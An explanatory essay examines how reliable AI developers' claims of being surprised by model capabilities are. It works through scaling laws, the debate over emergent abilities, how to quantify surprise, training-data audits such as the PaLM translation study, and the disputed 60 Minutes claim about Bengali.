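# How reliable are AI developers' claims that their models' capabilities surprised them?

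## What developers say, and why it matters whether they were surprised

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes make surprise claims, which are announcements that a model can do something they had not expected. A capability is anything a test can show a model doing, such as translating a language or finding a flaw in software. Surprise claims go back at least to 2017, and one of the main arguments for caution in AI policy now relies on them. They are hard to check because few people outside the company know what the developer expected beforehand, although anyone with access to the model can test whether the capability exists.

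### How a language model comes by its skills

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers (its parameters) that start out random. In pretraining, the first and most expensive stage, the developer runs text from across the internet through the network. At each point the network gives a probability to every word that might come next. The training algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly so that the actual next word gets a higher probability in similar contexts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, reports that pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, the developer trains the model on good examples and rewards the kinds of answer it wants, to turn the text predictor into a usable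 assistant.

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. If the model gave probability *p* to the word that came next, its loss on that word is −log *p*. Its loss on a whole text is the average over the words. With natural logarithms, the loss is about 0.69 for a word given a probability of 0.5 and about 4.6 for a word given a probability of 0.01.

As models grow, loss falls in a regular way. Researchers train a series of small models, plot the loss of each against the computation it used, and fit a curve such as

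L(C) = L∞ + a·C^(−b)

where C is the amount of computation, a and b are positive constants that the fit supplies, and L∞ is a floor that no amount of computation removes. A curve of this kind is a scaling law; other versions also take in the amount of data and the number of parameters. Bowman (2023), in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, gives the example of GPT-4, which OpenAI released that year. The company forecast a key overall measure of the model's performance from small models that together took about 0.1% of the resources of the final one.

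Predicting a model's loss is different from predicting its skills. Developers measure skills with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Bowman shows results on 202 tasks from BIG-Bench, one of the broadest benchmarks. Overall performance rises with scale, but on a single task larger models may improve gradually, improve suddenly, stay level or get worse. An ability is called emergent when smaller models perform near chance and larger ones perform well above it. The usual example is adding three-digit numbers. The term describes how performance changes with scale and does not by itself mean that nobody expected the result. An explainer from CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, describes an older and wider sense of the term. The behaviour of an ant colony is hard to work out from single ants, and in the same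 way everything a neural network can do emerges from numbers that no engineer chose.

This is why a general model may have skills that nobody listed beforehand. Programmers don't enter the fact that apples grow on trees (CSET's example) or a rule for adding numbers. Internet text contains sums, recipes, legal arguments and computer programs, and a network gets better at predicting them partly by learning the patterns behind them. Developers then test the model to find out which skills it has learned. Testing can confirm that a model has a capability but can't easily rule one out, because a better prompt, an added tool or a little more training may bring it out later. Searching for ways to bring out capabilities is called elicitation. Bowman recounts that OpenAI's 2020 model, GPT-3, had been in wide public use for several months before people discovered that it did better on hard problems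 if the user had it write out its reasoning.

### Surprise claims from 2017 to 2026

In 2017 OpenAI trained a network only to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017) says the researchers "were very surprised" when the network learned an interpretable feature, a single unit that tracked whether a review was favourable. Four years later the company found that its image generator could also transform existing pictures on instruction, and OpenAI's *DALL·E* (2021) says "We did not anticipate that this capability would emerge". In 2023 the CBS programme *60 Minutes* carried Google's account of a model that had picked up Bengali, and a voiceover quoted by CSET said that "some AI systems are teaching themselves skills that they weren't expected to have". In April 2026 *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng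 and colleagues, 2026), by Anthropic's security researchers, called the company's new model "strikingly capable" at computer security. According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Autonomously Discovers, Exploits Zero-Days*, Anthropic also said that the model's skill at attacking software had followed from broader improvements in reasoning about code and working independently.

Technology reporters now commonly repeat the idea that new abilities in language models often arise unexpectedly. A German news item, t3n's *Sorge vor Kontrollverlust* (2026), opens with this claim and gives no source or example.

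### The argument from surprise

Bowman, writing from New York University and Anthropic, made an early and careful version of the argument. More investment reliably lowers a model's loss and, on average, makes the model more useful, so a laboratory can spend many millions of dollars on a training run with reasonable confidence of getting something valuable. But it largely cannot predict which specific skills it will get, or at what size of model. One model may consistently fail at a task that a successor at five or ten times the scale, with the same kind of training, does well. The laboratory is therefore buying what Bowman calls a "mystery box", and it does not know what preparations it will need to release the contents responsibly. One of his main examples is GPT-3's ability to learn a new task from a handful of examples in the prompt, which he writes that OpenAI appears to have discovered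 only after training the model.

Bowman left the question of what to do about this to scholars, advocates and lawmakers outside the laboratories. The 2023 open letter, however, called for a six-month pause on giant AI experiments and described a dangerous race to "unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities".

The argument is that the people who build these models know more about them than anyone else, yet have repeatedly failed to anticipate what the models could do. So nobody can yet say which capabilities the next model will have, and some of them could be dangerous. It would therefore be prudent to test models thoroughly before release and to have safeguards ready, even if they may prove unnecessary. Some would add that the law should require both.

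The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes the case more cautiously. It states that new capabilities "sometimes emerge unpredictably" and that developers cannot always predict what behaviours will appear when they train a new model. This creates an "evidence dilemma" for governments, because acting early may lead to ineffective or even harmful rules, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. The report recommends no policies, and it notes that researchers disagree about how unpredictable the jumps in capability are. It also reports that several developers released new models with additional safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons.

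The best-known objection to inferring unpredictability from sudden jumps comes from Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo, computer scientists at Stanford University, who argued in 2023 that many of the jumps result from how researchers score the tests. Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), a report on their work from the university's AI institute, explains that a test that accepts only the exact answer treats an error of one digit as no better than an error of a billion. Such scoring can make steady improvement look like a jump. If a model gets each digit of a four-digit answer right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*⁴. As *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the exact-answer score rises from 6% to 24% to 66%. Of the 29 metrics the three researchers examined, 25 showed no emergent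 abilities. Schaeffer concluded that if artificial general intelligence arrives, "we should be able to see it coming".

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. As CSET points out, researchers devised the smoother metrics after seeing the jumps, and it is unclear whether anyone can find such metrics in advance. Partial credit is easy to give for adding numbers, but it is not obvious what to measure for planning a biological attack, the explainer's harder example. Nor does any metric help with a capability that nobody thought to measure. An almost-correct answer may also have little practical value, so the all-or-nothing score can be the one that matters.

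Much of the policy argument would hold even if every surprise claim were false, because the uneven trends on BIG-Bench and the forecasting competition that Bowman cites do not depend on anyone's memory. In summer 2021, the competition asked experienced forecasters, who had access to experts and a cash incentive, to predict how well language models would do on two specific tasks over the next four years. Within one year, the results had substantially exceeded the consensus forecast for 2024. CSET adds that the forecasts made in 2022 for the following year were much more accurate. These cases do not show whether the laboratories predicted more accurately than outsiders, who may do badly because they lack the developers' data and internal results. Only surprise among the developers would show that inside knowledge does not help much, and the public evidence of that surprise consists largely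 of what developers say about themselves.

### What goes wrong if the claims are unreliable

If developers exaggerate their surprise, the public may think AI is more mysterious than it is. Lawmakers may then attribute the surprise to the technology, when it partly reflects how little a company examined its models or how it likes to talk about its products. They may stop asking companies for forecasts because they think forecasting is impossible, and accept after an accident that nobody could have foreseen it. The *60 Minutes* voiceover is a mild example. CSET lists it among the popular exaggerations and observes that no scientific definition of emergence ever included the idea that models "teach themselves".

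Conversely, a developer that claims to have foreseen a result it did not foresee, or doesn't mention its surprise, makes forecasting look more reliable than it is. Governments and the company's own safety staff will then plan around those forecasts and have too little warning if the next model becomes dangerous sooner than expected. CSET gives the example of a model that, at a certain scale, suddenly becomes able to find and exploit critical flaws in software. Defenders would find that harder to handle than the same ability developing gradually.

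The House Science Committee overstated what the Stanford paper showed when it wrote that the earlier research on emergent abilities had been "debunked by rigorous statistical analysis". The earlier researchers, most of them at Google, had warned in 2022 that all-or-nothing metrics could make gradual improvement look like emergence. The Stanford group had also not shown that anyone could predict the jumps beforehand.

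### Three separate questions

A single surprise claim raises three questions, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

Careful testing can show whether a capability is real. A model may score well on a benchmark because it memorized the questions during training, and most developers neither track nor disclose this contamination, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Controlled tests also often overstate how useful a system is in practice.

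Evidence about whether a developer expected a result has to date from before the result. The evidence should show what probability or range the developer would have given the outcome at the time. A team that gave a result a 5% chance and a team that gave it 40% could both truthfully say afterwards that they had not expected it, though it should have surprised the first team far more. People within a company may also have had different expectations.

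To judge whether a developer reports its expectation accurately, we have to compare what the company says now with what its staff thought at the time. The two can differ without dishonesty, because people misremember and some of the testimony comes late. Dario Amodei, who helped to lead the work on GPT-3 at OpenAI and now heads Anthropic, was still discussing in interviews years afterwards what that model had taught him. The accuracy of the report is also separate from whether the capability is real, since a developer can accurately report surprise at a result that later proves to be an artefact of a contaminated benchmark, or wrongly report surprise at a real capability.

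Outsiders are least able to answer the last two questions. Developers know what data they used and how their models performed in internal tests, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that much of this information remains undisclosed, partly for legitimate commercial reasons. t3n reports that OpenAI has for the first time published internal measurements of its systems' progress, which AI companies mostly keep secret. Such measurements help establish what a model can do, but finding out what its developers expected would require the forecasts, plans and messages they wrote before training it.

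## Unexpected, untrained, unnoticed and sudden are different things

"It surprised us" can mean four different things, and anyone checking the claim against a developer's old forecasts and messages first needs to know which one the developer means. A capability is unexpected if the developer, asked before seeing the result, would have given it a low probability. It is untrained if the developer did not set out to teach it. It is unnoticed if the finished model had it for some time before anyone elicited it. It is sudden if smaller models in a series lack it and a larger one has it. Only "unexpected" describes what people believed, while the other three describe how they built the model, how they tested it, and how its scores change with size.

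GPT-3's ability to pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt was untrained, because OpenAI trained the model only to predict text. But it was probably not unexpected. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) note that an earlier model had already shown the ability weakly, scoring 4% on one question-answering benchmark. They argue that because loss falls smoothly with scale, it was "plausible" that this ability would also grow strongly, and they present GPT-3 as the test of that hypothesis. On most tasks, performance improved fairly smoothly from small models to large ones. This seems to conflict with Bowman's remark that OpenAI appears to have discovered the ability only after training GPT-3. The researchers knew of the ability from the earlier model's 4% score, but they published their reasoning together with the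 results instead of registering a prediction beforehand, and the strength of the effect may still have surprised them.

A capability can also be unexpected even when the developer trained for it. Ramesh, Pavlov and colleagues (2021) write in *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation* that their image generator, DALL·E, generalised in ways they "did not originally anticipate". Their first example is its drawing of a tapir made of accordion. They had trained DALL·E to draw pictures that match captions, and they found this result in their own tests.

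A sudden jump in capability can be predictable. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a model can solve at a given difficulty only if it has a minimum number of layers, the processing stages through which a network passes its input. A developer who trained a series of models with increasing numbers of layers would see failure turn into success, and anyone who knew the minimum could predict where that would happen.

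Showing a capability that is unnoticed but not unexpected, untrained or sudden takes an invented example. Suppose a developer trains a model on legal texts from forty countries, sees steady progress on every law test it runs, and would have expected the model to know Portuguese tenancy law. Nobody asks the model about Portuguese law until a customer does, a year after release.

Researchers also conflate these meanings. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) uses "emergent" for sudden abilities and concludes that nobody can predict them simply by extrapolating from smaller models. It later calls the same abilities unpredictable in another sense, because pretraining does not explicitly include the tasks and because "we likely do not know the full scope" of what the models can do. The word "emergent" therefore covers sudden, untrained and unnoticed abilities.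 *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), a complexity-science paper, paraphrases the 2022 paper as describing "sudden, unexpected" capacities. It also cites studies of analogies and legal reasoning that call an ability emergent merely because nobody explicitly trained for it.

### What OpenAI wrote about DALL·E

The DALL·E announcement of 5 January 2021 combines two of the meanings in one sentence, which is easier to understand if you know how the model works. DALL·E processes a caption and a picture as one stream of up to 1,280 tokens, which are small chunks of text or image, and learns to predict each token from those before it. The picture takes up 1,024 of these tokens, arranged in a 32-by-32 grid. In one test, Ramesh and colleagues supplied the top 15 rows of a photograph of a cat and a caption asking for the same cat as a sketch at the bottom. The model filled in the remaining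 rows with a sketch of a similar-looking cat.

OpenAI wrote that it had not anticipated this capability, and that it "made no modifications to the neural network or training procedure to encourage it". The first claim is that the result was unexpected, and the second is that the skill was untrained. The second is only weak evidence for the first, because OpenAI made no special provision for GPT-3's learning from examples either, and its researchers had thought that result plausible.

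The claim about training covers only the network and the procedure, not the data, which consisted of 250 million pairs of pictures and text from the internet. Some of those pictures may have shown a photograph beside a sketch of the same thing, with a matching caption. Only an audit of the training data could show whether any did.

OpenAI's announcement gives reasons to think the result should have seemed moderately improbable. DALL·E was a version of GPT-3, which could already translate a sentence into French when a user asked for it in words. OpenAI also says the training procedure lets the model redraw any rectangular part of a picture that extends to the bottom-right corner, in keeping with the caption. The ability to complete half a picture therefore followed from the design. The remaining surprise was that the completion would copy a particular cat and change its style as instructed,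 and OpenAI gives no probability for that.

In the technical paper, which followed in February, the researchers express surprise when they introduce the accordion tapir. They discuss image translation two paragraphs later and say it works "to a limited degree of reliability". So OpenAI expressed surprise about different skills in the announcement and the paper. Although the announcement uses the word "emerge", it describes a single model of 12 billion parameters, so OpenAI doesn't claim a jump in either passage. The company says the results motivated it to try DALL·E on Raven's matrices, an old visual IQ test. This is some evidence that the surprise was sincere, since people do change their plans when something unexpected turns up, but a follow-up planned all along would look the same from outside.

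### Putting a number on surprise

If a developer gave a result probability *p* beforehand, the usual measure of how surprising the result is, in bits, is

S = −log₂ *p*

This is the formula for a language model's loss on a word, with logarithms to base 2. A result with a 50% chance carries 1 bit of surprise, the same as a coin landing heads. A 5% chance gives 4.3 bits, a little more than four heads in a row, and a 1% chance gives 6.6. A team that had given the result a 40% chance could report only 1.3 bits of surprise.

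The number of bits depends heavily on how one describes the result. Imagine twenty kinds of picture editing, each with an independent 5% chance of working. The sketch of the cat, named in advance, would carry 4.3 bits. But the chance that at least one of the twenty works is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, which carries only 0.6 bits. A developer who tries all twenty and then announces the one that worked will tend to feel the larger surprise, because the description comes after the result. The number also depends on the standard of success. For each caption in its announcement, OpenAI showed the best 32 of 512 pictures, as ranked by another model, and a capability is much more likely to appear in the best of 512 tries than in every try.

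If nobody had thought of a skill, nobody had estimated how likely it was to appear. One can still guess what the developer would have said if asked, but the answer is a loose reconstruction, because asking the question already draws attention to the possibility.

### Why a list of surprises means little by itself

Suppose a developer considers 200 independent skills before training a model and gives each a 5% chance of appearing. If the developer is perfectly calibrated, meaning that events it gives a 5% chance happen 5% of the time, it should expect 200 × 0.05 = 10 of the skills to appear. The standard deviation is √(200 × 0.05 × 0.95), about 3, so anything from 4 to 16 would be unremarkable. The chance that none appears is 0.95²⁰⁰, about 1 in 28,500. After every training run, this developer could publish about ten true claims of surprise, each of 4.3 bits, none of which would be evidence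 of poor forecasting.

A reader who sees only the ten announcements can't tell this developer from one that gave 5% to each of 20 skills and saw half of them appear, which would be very poor forecasting. To tell them apart, the reader needs the whole list of forecasts, including those for skills that did not appear. Each skill that did not appear adds −log₂ 0.95, or 0.07 bits, of surprise. Over the full list of 200, the calibrated developer's surprise totals about 57 bits, as its own probabilities imply. If 40 skills had appeared instead of ten, the total would be about 185 bits, and the forecasts would have been too low.

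Real skills are not independent, because a model that gets better at following instructions may improve at dozens of things together. The expected number of surprises is still ten, but they come in clusters. In the extreme case, there is a 5% chance that all 200 skills appear together and a 95% chance that none does, so a single misjudgement leads to 200 announcements. Several surprises from one model are therefore weaker evidence of poor foresight than the same number spread over several unrelated models.

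Published research on jumps at least has a list of tasks to select from. Wei and colleagues sorted all 210 BIG-Bench tasks by hand. They listed 58 as improving smoothly with model size and 25 as jumping with GPT-3 or Google's LaMDA models. More jumped with PaLM, a larger Google model, and dozens stayed at the level of guessing. They acknowledge that the sorting involved judgement, and two of them had to agree on every task they labelled emergent. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, the Stanford critique of sudden jumps by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, includes one of the tasks they listed as smooth, on the periodic table, as a published example of emergence. Schaeffer and colleagues also warn of chance findings, because BIG-Bench offers so many combinations of task, metric and model family. They put the number at about a million, but their inputs of 220 tasks, about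 40 metrics and about 10 families multiply to about 88,000, which is still enough for a few jumps to appear by luck.

### Predictable loss and unpredictable skills

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) argue in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that large models have a highly predictable loss but specific skills that nobody can predict. Bowman drew the same contrast a year later. Loss follows a scaling law across several orders of magnitude with only tiny deviations. By contrast, GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters add three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time, while the model with 13 billion does so 8% of the time and the one with 175 billion 80%.

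They give two more examples. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%, DeepMind's Gopher models with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 30%, while the largest, with 280 billion, scored 60%. When Google's models grew from 68 to 138 billion parameters, the share of their generated programs that solved the given problem rose from 6% to 13%, though the previous hundredfold increase in size had brought only very small gains. The researchers say it is not clear when or why such changes occur. Their intuition is that any one task is a tiny part of what a model can produce, so performance on it can change quickly while the model's overall output changes slowly, much as the weather on a given day is harder to predict than a seasonal average.

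These figures are stronger evidence of a large difference between small and large models than of a sudden jump. Wei and colleagues list no Gopher model between 7.1 and 280 billion parameters, and GPT-3 had none between 13 and 175 billion. With gaps that wide, nobody can tell whether performance jumped suddenly or rose steeply but continuously.

The figures also don't show what anybody expected. Eight of the Anthropic researchers, including Tom Brown, Jared Kaplan and Dario Amodei, had also co-written the GPT-3 paper. They were well placed to say what OpenAI had forecast for addition, but their account of the example gives scores and no forecasts. They do write that, "surprisingly", language models become better simple recommendation systems as they grow. But the improvement was gradual, and they had chosen the experiment to illustrate smooth progress, so they were probably only mildly surprised.

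One jump did contradict an expectation already in print. When shown a single worked example, GPT-3 did no better than guessing on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Wei and colleagues recount that the GPT-3 researchers suspected the model's architecture or training objective was the cause, and suggested trying a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later beat guessing without that change by being larger, at 540 billion parameters. This is better evidence of an unexpected result than any score curve, because the diagnosis was published before the result. The evidence is still imperfect because the GPT-3 researchers attached no probability to their diagnosis and worked at a different company from the people who got the result.

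Size only partly explains when a skill appears. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters did better than guessing, while GPT-3 and a LaMDA model, each more than twice as large, did not. Wei and colleagues suggest better data and differences in architecture as possible reasons. A forecaster who knows the size at which a skill appeared in one company's models could easily be wrong about another company's.

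### Capabilities that people found late

Ganguli and colleagues also argue that a developer may not know most of what a finished model can do, because some skills appear only when someone gives it the right input. Their example is AI Dungeon, a fantasy game that ran on a specially adapted GPT-3. Players worked out how to make the game discuss any subject, which gave them access to GPT-3's full range of abilities.

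Chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning, is the case with the largest consequences. By Bowman's account, people discovered it only months after GPT-3 came into wide use. Wei and colleagues report that it beats ordinary prompting only once training reaches about 10²³ arithmetic operations, which corresponds to roughly 100 billion parameters. A laboratory that tried it on a small model first would have seen no benefit and might reasonably have dropped it. One variant needs no worked examples in the prompt. Wei and colleagues list it as an ability of full-size GPT-3 and cite a paper from 2022, two years after the model came out.

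In 2020 OpenAI's staff could have perfectly forecast GPT-3's score on mathematical problems under ordinary prompts and still have underestimated what the model could do. Their mistake, if it was one, would have been to overlook a technique that hardly anyone had thought of. Late discoveries also make the claim "we did not expect this" ambiguous, because it could refer to what a company's staff expected before training or to what they expected after a year of using the model, and the two can differ widely.

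Failed attempts at elicitation are hard to interpret for the same reason. In MIT CSAIL's *Notes on Teaching GPT-3 Adding Numbers*, researchers gave GPT-3 a prompt that laid out addition step by step. At first glance, the prompt did not help for several number lengths, and the researchers could not tell whether the model was unable to use the steps or the prompt was poor.

### How scoring can produce a jump

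The Stanford group's explanation of sudden jumps starts from the scaling law. Suppose a model's loss on each digit of an answer falls steadily as the model grows. The chance of getting one digit right is then e^(−loss). If errors are independent, the chance of getting a whole four-digit answer right is the fourth power, e^(−4 × loss). The table shows invented figures in which the loss per digit halves with every tenfold increase in model size.

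| Size (smallest = 1) | Loss per digit | One digit right | Average wrong digits out of four | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 20% | 3.2 | 0.2% |
| 10 | 0.8 | 45% | 2.2 | 4% |
| 100 | 0.4 | 67% | 1.3 | 20% |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 82% | 0.7 | 45% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 0.4 | 67% |

The loss in this series improves at a constant rate and the number of wrong digits declines gradually, but the last column alone shows almost nothing at the two smallest sizes and then a rapid rise. A short test can make the rise look even more sudden. With 100 questions, the smallest model has about an 85% chance of getting none right, so its tiny ability would look like none.

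Applying the same arithmetic backwards to GPT-3's three-digit addition scores, and treating the answers as four digits long, gives a per-digit accuracy of at most 32% for the small models, 53% at 13 billion parameters and 95% at 175 billion. That improvement is considerable, but far less dramatic than the scores' rise from under 1% to 80%. The calculation is rough because errors in addition are not independent (a mistake in carrying affects the next digit) and because, as MIT CSAIL points out, GPT-3 does not process numbers digit by digit.

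Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on four GPT-3 models that they could query, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they kept the models' answers but counted wrong digits instead of exact matches, the jumps became smooth curves. When they added test questions, they found that even the smallest models beat chance. Accuracy also fell with answer length roughly as the formula predicts. In BIG-Bench, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two metrics, exact match and a multiple-choice score that gives full marks or none, out of the 39 they counted (29 in Stanford HAI's report on their work). The significance of that share depends on how many tasks use those two metrics. Rescoring fixed answers is a cleaner test. When they rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice answers with a measure that accounts for the model's confidence, its jumps disappeared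 too. They also produced jumps in image models, which weren't known for them, by choosing a strict enough pass mark.

They add that language models may well have some emergent abilities, and that their own claim covers only some of those already reported.

### Replies to the scoring argument

Wei and colleagues had considered the scoring explanation a year earlier and thought it incomplete. On three tasks in which the model writes out an answer, they found the jump under every metric BIG-Bench provides, including several that give partial credit. Schaeffer and colleagues later showed by simulation that two common partial-credit metrics also fall steeply when the error rate rises a little, which somewhat weakens Wei and colleagues' argument.

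*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) presents a stronger one. Its researchers tested models throughout training on MMLU and C-Eval, a Chinese counterpart, and plotted performance against pretraining loss instead of model size. They used ordinary accuracy and two continuous measures, one of them the same confidence-sensitive score that had smoothed out LaMDA's jumps. All three began to improve markedly only once the loss had dropped below a certain level. If that holds generally, it should help forecasters, since developers can predict loss well, but somebody must first train a model past the threshold to find it. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also cites evidence that two models can predict text equally well and still differ dramatically in their skills.

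The survey describes another kind of jump that remains when the metric changes. When researchers train the same model from different random starting points, the results can fall into two groups, one with the skill and one without. The average over many runs then rises gradually with model size, but results from single runs may jump. A company that can afford to train its largest model only once may not get the average result.

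Most later reviewers take a middle position. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) holds that some but not all emergence is a mirage, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends that anyone claiming a jump try a continuous score, vary the prompts, separate easy questions from hard ones, and search inside the network for signs of progress that precede the visible change. These checks would settle whether a capability is sudden, one of the four meanings.

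### A smooth curve is not a forecast

A smooth curve does not prove that the developer saw the result coming. Suppose two teams have each trained only the two smallest models in the table above. The first team plots the loss per digit, notices that it halved, and extends the line. It correctly predicts an exact score of 20% for the next model. The second team looks only at the exact scores, 0.2% and 4%, and thinks a score of 20% or more is unlikely. Both teams' models fit the same smooth curve, so a researcher who draws it three years later cannot tell from it which team expected the result.

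Drawing the curve beforehand is also harder than drawing it afterwards, as CSET's objection about the smoother metrics implies. A backtest limited to information available at the time could show that a good forecast was possible. Showing that someone made one requires dated evidence, such as OpenAI's advance prediction of GPT-4's overall performance.

Researchers have had a smooth curve and still been unable to predict a jump from it. In an appendix to the 2022 paper, Wei and colleagues took six BIG-Bench tasks on which LaMDA's scores had jumped and measured the loss on the correct answers. On all six, the loss was already falling in models that scored no better than chance. They concluded that the small models were improving in ways the scores did not capture. But they also wrote that the analysis did not straightforwardly indicate how to predict such jumps, because they could not tell from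 the falling loss at what size the scores would start to rise.

The smooth curve in the scoring argument is therefore a good reason to doubt a developer who says that nobody could have foreseen a jump, but not a reason to doubt one who says only that its own staff didn't foresee it.

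## Claims that the model was never taught the skill

Developers who say a capability surprised them sometimes add that they never taught the model the skill. Outsiders can test this part of the claim best, because it concerns a fixed collection of text rather than what somebody once believed. One clear example of the skill in the training data disproves it, even if the developer was sincere. A search that finds nothing is weaker evidence, since an example may be somewhere the searchers did not look. Anthropic made this kind of claim when it said that Claude Mythos Preview's hacking skills followed from broader improvements, but outsiders cannot check it because they do not have the training data.

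### How a training-data audit works

Engineers usually train translation software on sentences paired with their translations. Google did not deliberately include such pairs when it trained PaLM, its 540-billion-parameter language model of 2022, yet PaLM could translate. In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) investigated whether the training data contained translations by accident. Cherry and Foster worked at Google, and the team could search the data's 780 billion tokens.

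They cut the text into excerpts of up to 2,048 tokens, each from a single document, and ran a program that labelled the language of every token. An excerpt counted as bilingual if it contained at least ten English tokens in a row and at least five in a row from one of 44 other languages. About 1.4% of the excerpts qualified.

The researchers then read 100 of the English–French excerpts. Fifty-five had nothing to do with translation. They were web pages with unrelated text in each language, bibliographies, and conversations that switched between languages. Twenty contained translations, another 20 contained looser matches such as a French quotation with an English summary, and five were errors by the program.

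To count the translations, Briakou and colleagues used a second program that converts a sentence into a list of numbers, so that sentences with the same meaning get similar lists even in different languages. They kept the pairs whose lists were similar enough and discarded doubtful ones, such as pairs in which one sentence was more than twice as long as the other. They found at least one pair in 0.34% of all excerpts. They put the total at over 30 million pairs, although their counts for the separate languages add up to about 28 million.

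To check that the pairs were real translations, they also trained a small French-to-English system on 3.3 million of them. It scored 37.3 on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures overlap with human translations. A system trained on the same number of pairs from a standard research collection scored 38.1.

By the paper's figures, roughly one excerpt in 150,000 contained an English–Bengali translation, so a person who read 1,000 excerpts at random instead of running this search would have had less than a 1% chance of finding one.

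### What an audit can miss

Briakou and colleagues describe their counts as a lower bound. They looked only for whole sentences paired with English inside the same excerpt, so they would have missed an entry in a bilingual dictionary, a Hindi–Bengali translation, or a book whose translation was on another website. A model may also learn part of a language from related languages. M. Alex O. Vasilescu, a researcher at MIT quoted by The Daily Beast, pointed out that Bengali overlaps with Assamese, Oriya and Hindi. Translation is also easy to search for, because a program can recognise an example of it. It is much less clear what a program should look for to find examples of planning or persuasion.

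An audit can also miss the source of a skill by checking only the data from early in training. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) traced the habit of writing "wait" before correcting a step in a calculation, using the intermediate versions that developers released of OLMo-3, an open model. The model wrote the word about 0.04 times per thousand tokens after pretraining and 4.03 times after mid-training, a further stage whose data included written-out reasoning. Anyone who searched only the pretraining text might have concluded that nobody had taught the model this habit.

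The largest gap is undisclosed training data, as GPT-4's chess playing illustrates. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. That December, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a weak model could supervise a much stronger one, using chess puzzles in one of its tests. An appendix mentions that GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games in Portable Game Notation, a text format for recording moves. Until then, a person who saw GPT-4 play chess could easily have supposed that it had worked out the game from scattered remarks about it.

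The OpenAI researchers warn that the pretraining data could weaken their own conclusions, since strong models' abilities may be "artificially easy" to bring out because the models saw people performing at that level during pretraining. OpenAI did not claim here that its models' chess ability was a surprise, but if it had done so in the summer of 2023, nobody outside the company could have checked whether the games were in the data.

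### Bengali on *60 Minutes*

The best-known claim that a model was never taught its skill comes from the *60 Minutes* programme of 16 April 2023. It was made by the presenter, Scott Pelley, who did not work for Google. In the CBS News transcript, *Is artificial intelligence advancing too quickly?*, his voiceover gives an example of unexpected skills: a Google program adapted on its own after someone prompted it in the language of Bangladesh, "which it was not trained to know".

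James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, next says that "we discovered" that with "very few amounts of prompting in Bengali" the program could translate "all of Bengali", and that Google was now trying to reach a thousand languages. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, then says that people in the field call one aspect of these systems a "black box", because "you can't quite tell why it said this". He does not mention Bengali anywhere in the programme.

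Pelley therefore made both claims, that the skill was unexpected and that the model had not been trained in it. Manyika's word "discovered" suggests that Google found the skill by trying the model out, but he did not say what anyone had expected. The Daily Beast criticised Pichai for not objecting to the claims. However, Rev's *Google's Developers on the Future of AI on 60 Minutes Transcript* labels the sentence about training as narration, separate from the interviews, so the two executives may not have heard it before the broadcast.

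Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face who had co-led Google's AI ethics team, checked the claim against Google's own paper on PaLM, which listed Bengali among the training languages. BuzzFeed News reported that Bengali made up 0.026% of the data, and The Daily Beast reported about 194 million tokens. These figures roughly agree, since 194 million is 0.025% of PaLM's 780 billion training tokens. They are also consistent with the later audit, in which Briakou and colleagues counted 826,933 excerpts in Bengali alone. If the total was 194 million tokens, those excerpts would average about 235 tokens each.

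Pelley's statement was false. Bengali's 0.026% share of the training text amounted to 194 million tokens. Even if each Bengali word took five tokens, that would be nearly 40 million words, or several hundred novels' worth.

Google spokesperson Jason Post told BuzzFeed News that the company had never claimed PaLM wasn't trained in Bengali. He said Google had trained the model on "basic sentence completion" in many languages, including Bengali, but had not trained it to translate or to answer questions. He said PaLM had "learned these emergent capabilities on its own". Post's statement is accurate about what Google's executives said on the programme. It also replaces Pelley's claim with a narrower one, that PaLM was taught Bengali but not how to translate it.

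Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, objected separately to Manyika's phrase "all of Bengali." She asked what it meant and how anyone had tested it. AIwire's *Sundar Pichai Interview Stokes Debate on True Capabilities of AI Chatbots* reports that she thought it would be impossible to test. Her objection concerns the size of the capability rather than its origin, and Google did not address it in its reply.

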